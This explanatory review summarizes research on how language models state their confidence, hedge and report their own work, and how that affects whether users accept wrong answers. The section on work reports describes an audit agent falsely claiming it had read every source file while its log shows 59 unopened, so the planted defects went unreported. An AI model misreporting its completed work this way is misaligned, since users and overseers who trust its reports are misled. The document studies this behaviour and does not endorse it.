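# AI models' statements about their own limits and their effect on user overreliance

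## Overreliance and the ways a model describes its limits

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes text in reply to text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and agents, which are programs that carry out longer jobs such as auditing a company's software. LLMs' answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. A user who cannot check an answer directly may look for clues in what the model says about itself, such as "I'm not sure", "90% confident" or "I have read every file". *Self-description* means anything a model says about its own reliability, abilities or completed work.

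If a model describes its limits accurately, and users understand and act on what it says, they should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting right ones. Either condition can fail, and researchers have tested them mostly in separate studies, some on models and some on people.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole they knew enough to spot. It also cites lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that an LLM had made up. The opposite error is *underreliance*, rejecting a model's output when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right outputs and rejecting or checking wrong ones.

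Both errors are older than LLMs. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people work with automated systems, describes the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost any benefit from them.

Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior," a distinction that later research has kept. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone may also doubt a system and depend on it anyway because there is no alternative. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish whether people are accepting wrong answers.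 To find that out, researchers have to compare what people accepted with what was correct in each case.

Even studies that measure reliance objectively often look at only one kind of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of reliance. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. If an experiment tracks only overreliance, a warning can look effective even when it discourages people from relying on any answer, right or wrong.

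### What happens when the advice is wrong

Incident reports give some sense of the harm from overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures of all kinds, and found that cases involving overreliance had grown in number as AI use spread. But these counts are a poor measure of how often overreliance happens, because users who never discover that an answer was wrong can't report it.

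Experiments can get closer, but they have their own difficulty because following advice is usually sensible when the adviser is usually right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by choosing questions the AI would get wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Little online text describes such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

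In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could choose to consult the model declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. In the repeat, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Accuracy fell as well. Across the groups that had no money at stake, participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and participants with AI got 9.2%. Those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have displaced some correct answers that people would have reached on their own. One of the experiments also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

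Small financial stakes reduced overreliance slightly. In one experiment, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Those with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the stakes, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% without the stakes, while people who had the same stakes but no AI declined 41% of the time. In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was about as large.

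These figures are not estimates of how often people go wrong in everyday use. The advice was nearly always bad, the questions all concerned film details, the stakes were small, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. Newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed on the hardest question, about a car in an Italian comedy, but often answered the others correctly. Where AI advice is better and people know the subject, underreliance can be more common than overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right.

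Marcoccia and colleagues printed all 18 recorded answers used as advice in the film experiments, and none of them signals doubt. One states that a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams* keeps a female capuchin monkey, but the pet is a cat. The experiments therefore measured how people respond to plain assertions. They did not test whether adding "I'm not sure, but" to the advice would have brought back some of the missing "I don't know" answers.

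### Five kinds of self-description

The most familiar kind of statement about a model's limits is attached to a single answer. A *hedge* is wording that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". A *verbalized confidence* is a level of confidence that the model states in its output, as a number ("70%") or in words ("fairly sure"). Small changes in wording can considerably affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those introduced with "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The rates for "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's" were 52% and 68%, though most dictionaries would treat the two phrases as equivalent.

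A *capability forecast* is a model's prediction, made before it finishes a task, of whether it will succeed. Such a forecast could help a user decide whether to give the model the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python coding problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model tested overestimated its success rate.

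Models also make claims about their abilities in general, often in passing. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the pirate ship question, it ended its reply with an offer for any particular album or film: "I can look up what's drawn on the bow". Whether it can depends on which tools are connected to the chatbot at that moment, and the user may have no way of seeing them.

Models' reports of the work they have done matter most with agents, because the user did not watch the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 told the user it had read the full source code, about 100 files. According to the record of its actions, it never opened 59 of them. Those 59 included three of the four files in which the researchers had planted defects, and the agent reported none of the four defects.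 A report that the model's own record contradicts in this way is an *overclaim*.

Finally, a *disclaimer* is a general warning that is the same for every answer, so it cannot identify which answers are wrong. ChatGPT and Gemini display one like "AI can make mistakes", which *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) used as the baseline in an experiment on health questions. The company usually writes the disclaimer and the interface displays it, so it is only loosely a self-description by the model.

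### From the model's reliability to the user's action

A self-description can reduce overreliance only by passing through a chain of four steps:

1. the model's actual reliability on the question or task;
2. what the model says about it;
3. what the user understands by that;
4. what the user then does.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) uses the term "uncertainty disclosure" for the same process, in which a system puts its uncertainty into a form people can read so that they can adjust how much they rely on it or decide where to check.

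A model's words may not match its reliability, for two reasons. Its *internal confidence*, the probability it assigns to its answer, may be high when the answer is wrong, or it may be low while the text sounds certain. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the probabilities of the words the model generates or by asking it the same question many times. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a stated confidence mixes the two problems, so an inaccurate figure alone does not show which one is the cause.

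A user may take "fairly sure" to mean 95% when the model's record would justify 60%, or may not notice the phrase. A user who understands that an answer is doubtful may still accept it because the deadline is in ten minutes. Raees and Papangelis list one experiment in which showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. One experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that giving users good information about uncertainty does not guarantee better decisions.

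### Measuring whether stated confidence is accurate

Researchers have standard measures for the first link in the chain. One is *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a model states 70% confidence in a large number of answers and 70% of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the standard formula. It sorts N answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers n in that bin:

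ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, half at 90% confidence and half at 60%. If 40 of the 50 answers at 90% are right, accuracy for that group is 80%, a gap of 10 points. If 30 of the 50 answers at 60% are right, the gap is zero. Each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

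A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. But a user with time to check only 20 of 100 answers can't tell from those figures which 20 to pick, and would find about four of the 20 errors by choosing at random. This is possible because ECE is not a proper scoring rule (a score for probability forecasts that is best, on average, when the forecaster states its true belief).

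The user in this case lacks *discrimination*, the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is guessing. By convention a tie counts as half a win, so the model that always says "80%" scores 0.5.

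A model can also score well on AUROC and poorly on ECE. Suppose it attaches 99% to all 80 of its right answers and 95% to all 20 of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and its ECE is about 0.20. Someone who had studied the model closely could use the difference between 95 and 99 to find every error, but an ordinary user would see "95%" and accept the answer. Similar crowding at high confidence is common. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. The wrong answers also clustered at high values.

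Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

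Yona and colleagues conclude that models should hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them, so that users can still benefit from those that are right. This is reasonable, but it assumes that users will still rely on hedged answers. If people rely on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, as they did in *Relying on the Unreliable*, hedging an answer has nearly the same effect as withholding it.

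### A worked example with 100 answers

The effect of hedging depends heavily on which answers the model hedges. In an example with invented numbers, a model gives 100 answers, 80 of which are right. Users accept 90% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones, whether or not the answer is right, because they can judge only by the wording.

| Hedges | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
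|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 72 | 80% |
| 20 hedges, on 15 wrong and 5 right answers | 10.5 | 69.5 | 87% |
| 20 hedges at random, on 4 wrong and 16 right answers | 16 | 64 | 80% |

When hedges are well placed, users accept 7.5 fewer wrong answers and 2.5 fewer right ones. When hedges are random, they accept two fewer wrong answers and eight fewer right ones. Both kinds make users more cautious, but only well-placed hedges make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Total acceptance drops from 90 answers to 80 in both cases, so an experiment that measured only acceptance could not distinguish useful hedges from useless ones.

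The well-placed hedges here have an AUROC of about 0.84 when treated as a two-level confidence signal, which is near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report.

The table leaves out what users do after rejecting an answer. Rejection improves the outcome only if the user has a better alternative. Suppose users replace each rejected answer with their own, and are right a fraction *q* of the time. Without hedges, they finish with 72 + 10*q* right answers. With well-placed hedges, they finish with 69.5 + 20*q*, which is more than without hedges if *q* is above 0.25. With random hedges, they finish with 64 + 20*q*, which is an improvement only if *q* is above 0.8, meaning the users are more accurate than the model.

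Even the threshold of 0.25 may be harder to reach than it looks, because questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for the user. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which reports an experiment with puzzles, cites an earlier study of this problem. In that study, confidence scores led people to favor the AI's high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

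Researchers disagree about how to count overreliance. Raees and Papangelis list the possible combinations of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision. When all three are wrong, the traditional approach counts the case as overreliance. A newer approach excludes every case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because they may simply overlap, which does not show whether the person can tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this choice by comparing results with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two.

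A user without a better answer than the AI's can still search, ask a colleague, or leave the question open. In the paid versions of the film experiments, a wrong answer cost 10 cents and a blank cost nothing, so a participant who had no idea what animal was on the pirate ship still did better by ignoring the AI and writing "I don't know".

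## The gap between a model's confidence and users' confidence in it

A language model computes a probability for every word it writes, but a chatbot's users normally see only the words. They have to use the answer and its explanation to judge how likely the model is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the model's internal confidence in its answers and people's confidence in the same answers after reading its explanations. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025).

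The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. All three are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the findings about readers are less likely to be out of date.

### Measuring both kinds of confidence

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as high school physics and world history. Each model's answer was the letter (A, B, C or D) to which it gave the highest probability. Its internal confidence was that probability, after the probabilities of the four letters were rescaled to add up to one. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions without answer options. It first wrote a short answer and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether that answer was true or false. Its internal confidence was the probability it gave to "true".

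In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's probabilities. The paper illustrates the gap with an invented case in which the model gives its answer a probability of 46% and a reader of the explanation puts it at 95%.

The table shows expected calibration error (ECE; lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better). The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

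| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

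Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between model and users the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. The calibration gap was wide on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because users overestimated the models, but small on the trivia questions. The discrimination gap was large in all three cases. Given one right and one wrong answer, users had more confidence in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These older models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues collected from the literature.

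The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers wanted a roughly even spread of internal confidence, so they included many more questions the model was unsure about than a user would normally encounter. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A participant who expected the model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions. The selection explains the discrimination gap less well, because AUROC depends only on whether right answers rank above wrong ones in confidence.

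People who thought they knew a subject were no better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference too small to count as evidence that expertise helped.

### Changing the wording and the length

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each kind came as a long explanation, a short one, and a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

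The wording strongly affected participants' confidence in the answers of all three models. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Both figures are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, which is unsurprising because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence.

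No participant took part in an experiment where the wording was linked to the model's internal confidence, although UC Irvine's announcement described it that way. The researchers simulated this link afterwards by discarding every rating in which the wording did not match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings where internal confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" ratings between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ratings above 75%. Matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2 (last column of the table).

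These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, users' AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE was 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations.

Participants may also have lost confidence because of bad arguments in the hedged explanations, as well as the hedges themselves. To produce these explanations, the researchers asked the model to write why it was not sure. On one physics question, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but when asked to explain its doubts, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions. A follow-up with 81 people reduced this problem by having the models reword their ordinary explanations, and found a similar improvement.

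When the model's wording matched its internal confidence, participants were better at judging the model, but their own answers were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could often see that an answer was doubtful but had no better one, and the experiment did not let them look anything up.

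### Whether models' own hedges track their confidence

Steyvers and colleagues chose the hedges themselves. A real chatbot chooses its own, and later studies have tested whether those choices carry information.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested how well models' hedging matches the correctness of their answers. They trained a small program on people's ratings of thousands of hedged sentences to convert such sentences into confidence scores. They then used it to score models' answers to plain questions and to questions with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. In a third condition, the models stated their confidence as a number. The results below are AUROC values on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. A refusal to answer counted as zero confidence.

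| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, when told to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

When GPT-5 was asked a plain question, how confident its wording sounded was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. An instruction to hedge made Claude Sonnet 4's wording quite informative but barely changed GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better when it gave its confidence as a number, while Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer would have had to test each model to know which format to use.

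Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared models' hedges with their internal confidence, so that errors in that confidence would not count against the wording. They also allowed a hedge to mean different things for different models. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it is 90% confident in, which would be odd English but still useful if it always did so. They therefore tested only whether each model used its hedges consistently.

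They ran 13 models on 11 sets of questions, with an instruction to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate internal confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted it:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / extra answers)

The researchers averaged the model's confidence over every sentence that contained "perhaps" to find its typical confidence when it used the word. They did the same for every other hedge and for sentences with no hedge.

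For GPT-5, the average internal confidence behind a hedge predicted confidence on new questions of the same kind fairly well, with a typical error of 0.11. On a different set of questions the error rose to 0.26, so a user who had learned what GPT-5 meant by "perhaps" in one subject would badly misjudge its confidence in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12, but largely because its hedges all meant nearly the same thing. Within a set of questions, their average confidence levels varied by only about 8% of the mean.

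Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. With models like these, a user can learn something from whether the model hedges, but little from whether it says "probably" or "possibly".

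### Turning a known probability into words

One possible explanation is that models are poor at translating probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates for events such as floods or an allergic reaction to a drug. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how firm the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

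The score, from 0 to 1, measures whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a deduction for unused phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its choices differed from the meanings experts assign to the phrases by an average of only 8 percentage points. The other models scored 0.78 or lower, though most of them were small. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the firmness of the estimate, and no model scored above 0.40.

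The low scores for firmness are less serious than they look. All the simulated estimates had fairly small standard deviations, from about 7 percentage points down to less than 1, and there is no convention for which of these should be called "highly certain". A model that called them all "somewhat certain" would lose most of its marks without misleading users much. Scoring the same choices against the variance of the estimates raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

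GPT-5.4's likelihood score shows that a recent model can choose a suitable phrase for a given probability. If such a model's hedges about its own answers are still uninformative, it is more likely because its wording does not depend on its internal confidence. This may be partly because training rewards answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer confident ones.

### The same phrase from a different assistant

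Even a well-chosen hedge can have different effects in different conversations. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *REL-A.I*, running three experiments of 50 people each with a trivia game like the one in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Participants saw a question and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". They could rely on the unseen answer, which won or lost points, or say they would look it up later, which scored nothing.

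In one experiment, participants played with two assistants that used the same moderate phrases, but one was otherwise confident and the other otherwise unsure. People relied on those phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the unsure assistant. "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from a speaker who usually says "it could be" than from one who usually says "I'm certain". Two equally well-calibrated assistants could therefore lead people to rely on the same phrase to different degrees.

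Participants also rated the unsure assistant as less competent than the confident one (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35), and fewer were willing to work with it again (40%, against 74%). A company that made its chatbot hedge more often might lose users even if the hedges were accurate.

The topic of the question had an effect of similar size. People relied on moderately confident answers 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 49.6% in law. They relied on openly doubtful answers 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 7.3% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, an assumption that did not fit the language models of 2024 well.

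The evidence on warmth is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the assistant seem much warmer, but they raised reliance by an average of only 1.7%. The paper's larger figure of 30% is the difference in reliance between participants who found the greeting assistant more competent and those who found it less so. The greeting may not have caused that difference, since people already inclined to rely on the assistant may have rated it more highly. The grammar of a hedge can also matter. Zhou and colleagues cite a medical experiment in which people relied less on hedges that contained a personal pronoun.

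### The same phrase in another language

Speakers of some languages routinely hedge more than speakers of others. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, examined whether models follow these habits and whether users allow for them. They had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in every answer. Native-level speakers rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases.

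GPT-4o largely followed local custom in how it expressed certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases expressed doubt, while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty. When it expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, but 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, so differences between people could not explain differences between the languages. The Japanese-English bilinguals relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase was strong, moderate or doubtful. They seem to have treated Japanese hedges partly as politeness, which is reasonable because Japanese speakers use them routinely. But this means that GPT-4o's extra hedging in Japanese discouraged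 reliance less than the same hedging would have in English.

Rathi and colleagues multiply results from the two halves of their study to estimate the chance that an answer stated with certainty is wrong and a person relies on it anyway. For GPT-4o, this was 7.5% in English (11.3% wrong × 66.3% relied on) and 11.7% in Japanese (14.9% × 78.9%). The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from a trivia game, so no participant actually accepted these wrong answers. The estimate covers only answers that sound certain, which were less common in Japanese, so it does not establish that Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall.

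### What people take "confidence" to mean

A percentage avoids the differences between phrases, but users may not know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about designs that labeled answers with high or low confidence. Some took "85% confidence" as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several moved between meanings during one interview. Mistaking confidence for verification is the most dangerous of these readings, because users then treat a statement that allows for error as a reason not to check.

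The same team surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, and 59% said the same for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot cited.

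In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The answer appeared either alone or with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with confident or doubtful wording.

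The confidence indicators had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. They were no better at spotting errors unaided, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63.

Confidence wording had much larger effects in the trivia games, probably because participants there had no other information to judge by. They also saw many phrases and could compare them. In this experiment, people read a complete, fluent answer with a single indicator, which is closer to ordinary use. Warren and colleagues suggest that seeing only one indicator may have weakened its effect.

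When participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the types of confidence indicator disappeared. The indicators can still be useful, because they are meant for people who do not yet know whether an answer is right. However, trust fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence indicator.

The researchers assigned both high and low confidence to right and wrong answers, so the experiment could not test whether accurate confidence indicators help. It also measured participants' opinions of the chatbot rather than whether they acted on its answers.

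### Numbers or words

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues summarize older research on communicating risk, which found that people with weak numeracy often misread numerical probabilities, while words are easier to grasp but mean different things to different people. Tao and colleagues ran into this variation in meaning when they built their scoring program. They consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They collected 50,000 ratings and kept only 12,762 after removing those too far from the average. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but a program trained on the ratings they kept will make hedges look more uniform in meaning than they are.

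The case for stating confidence as a number is that the number's meaning can be fixed. By definition, "85%" means the same thing even if the previous answer said "40%", and anyone with a record of a model's answers can check whether 85% of the answers given that number were right. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred percentages, which they found more exact. In the experiment, percentages produced slightly less initial trust than plain labels, but lower trust is an improvement only when the answer is wrong.

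The argument for expressing confidence in words is that people respond to them without instruction and a chatbot can include them in an ordinary reply. Steyvers and colleagues' results support using very few phrases. Three of them, tied to fixed levels of the model's internal confidence, gave users a third or more of the information they had been missing. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a model choosing freely among dozens of hedges would convey little more than that, and might convey less.

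The two formats can be combined. A system could measure internal confidence, select one of three phrases by a fixed rule, and state beside it how often answers with that phrase have been right. This would also keep users from reading "confident" as "already checked". However, confidence is hard for outside developers to measure. They often can't access commercial models' word probabilities, as Tao and colleagues point out, and the alternative of asking the same question ten times costs roughly ten times as much.

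## Medical answers that begin "I'm not sure, but"

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could often see that an answer was doubtful, but they had no way to find a better one. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, and some of those answers began with a hedge. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

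### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer from memory and that an ordinary web search would not settle at once. One asked whether spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and assigned them at random to four groups:

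- 114 people answered the questions without AI.
- 104 people saw plain answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A".
- 92 people saw the same answers, half of them with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
- 94 people saw the same answers, half of them with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The fictional search engine's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight were right. One of the wrong answers was that spironolactone has FDA approval for acne.

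The researchers picked the hedged answers at random for each participant, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. This differs from a system that hedges when its confidence is low. The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, while the rest of the text stayed the same. This made hedged answers less direct, which may account for part of the effect.

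For each question, the researchers recorded whether the participant's final answer was correct, whether it matched the AI's, how long it took and whether the participant clicked a link. Participants also rated their confidence and listed the sources they had used. Agreement with the AI does not prove reliance on it, because people may reach the same answer alone. Among participants without AI, 58.4% of answers matched the one the AI would have given.

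### Agreement, checking and accuracy

The figures below are averages from statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between questions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw only plain answers.

| Measure | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 58.4%* | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
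| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Reported doing their own web search | 92.9%* | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57* | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Correct final answers | 74.2%* | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |

People who saw plain AI answers did worse than people who had no AI, but were just as confident in their final answers. Most of them did not run their own search, even though the instructions had warned them that the system's answers might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing.

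First-person hedges undid most of this loss, but only brought accuracy back to about the level people reached without AI. People without AI also finished each question about half a minute sooner, though this may be partly because they had no AI answer to read or rate.

Hedges encouraged some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. They reported using the AI's answer for 57.4% of hedged answers and 73.2% of plain ones. In the impersonal group, use of the AI's answer fell by a similar amount, but the increase in searching was not statistically significant.

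These self-reports probably overstate how much people read. In the three groups with AI, participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer".

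The effect on agreement was far smaller than in the trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*. One likely reason is that participants here had to choose yes or no. Someone who doubted the AI but found nothing better had little reason to choose the opposite answer.

### Whether accuracy improved

Later papers disagree about whether hedges made people more accurate in this experiment. The paper's tables contain two different comparisons, which explains the confusion.

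The abstract's comparison between groups is correct. People who saw first-person hedges on half of their answers got 72.8% of all questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges, a statistically significant difference. The gain for impersonal hedges, to 67.9%, is not significant.

People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with a plain one. In the impersonal group, the figures were 70.3% and 69.4%. Neither difference is significant. First-person hedges raised people's accuracy overall, but people were not measurably more accurate on the questions where a hedge appeared.

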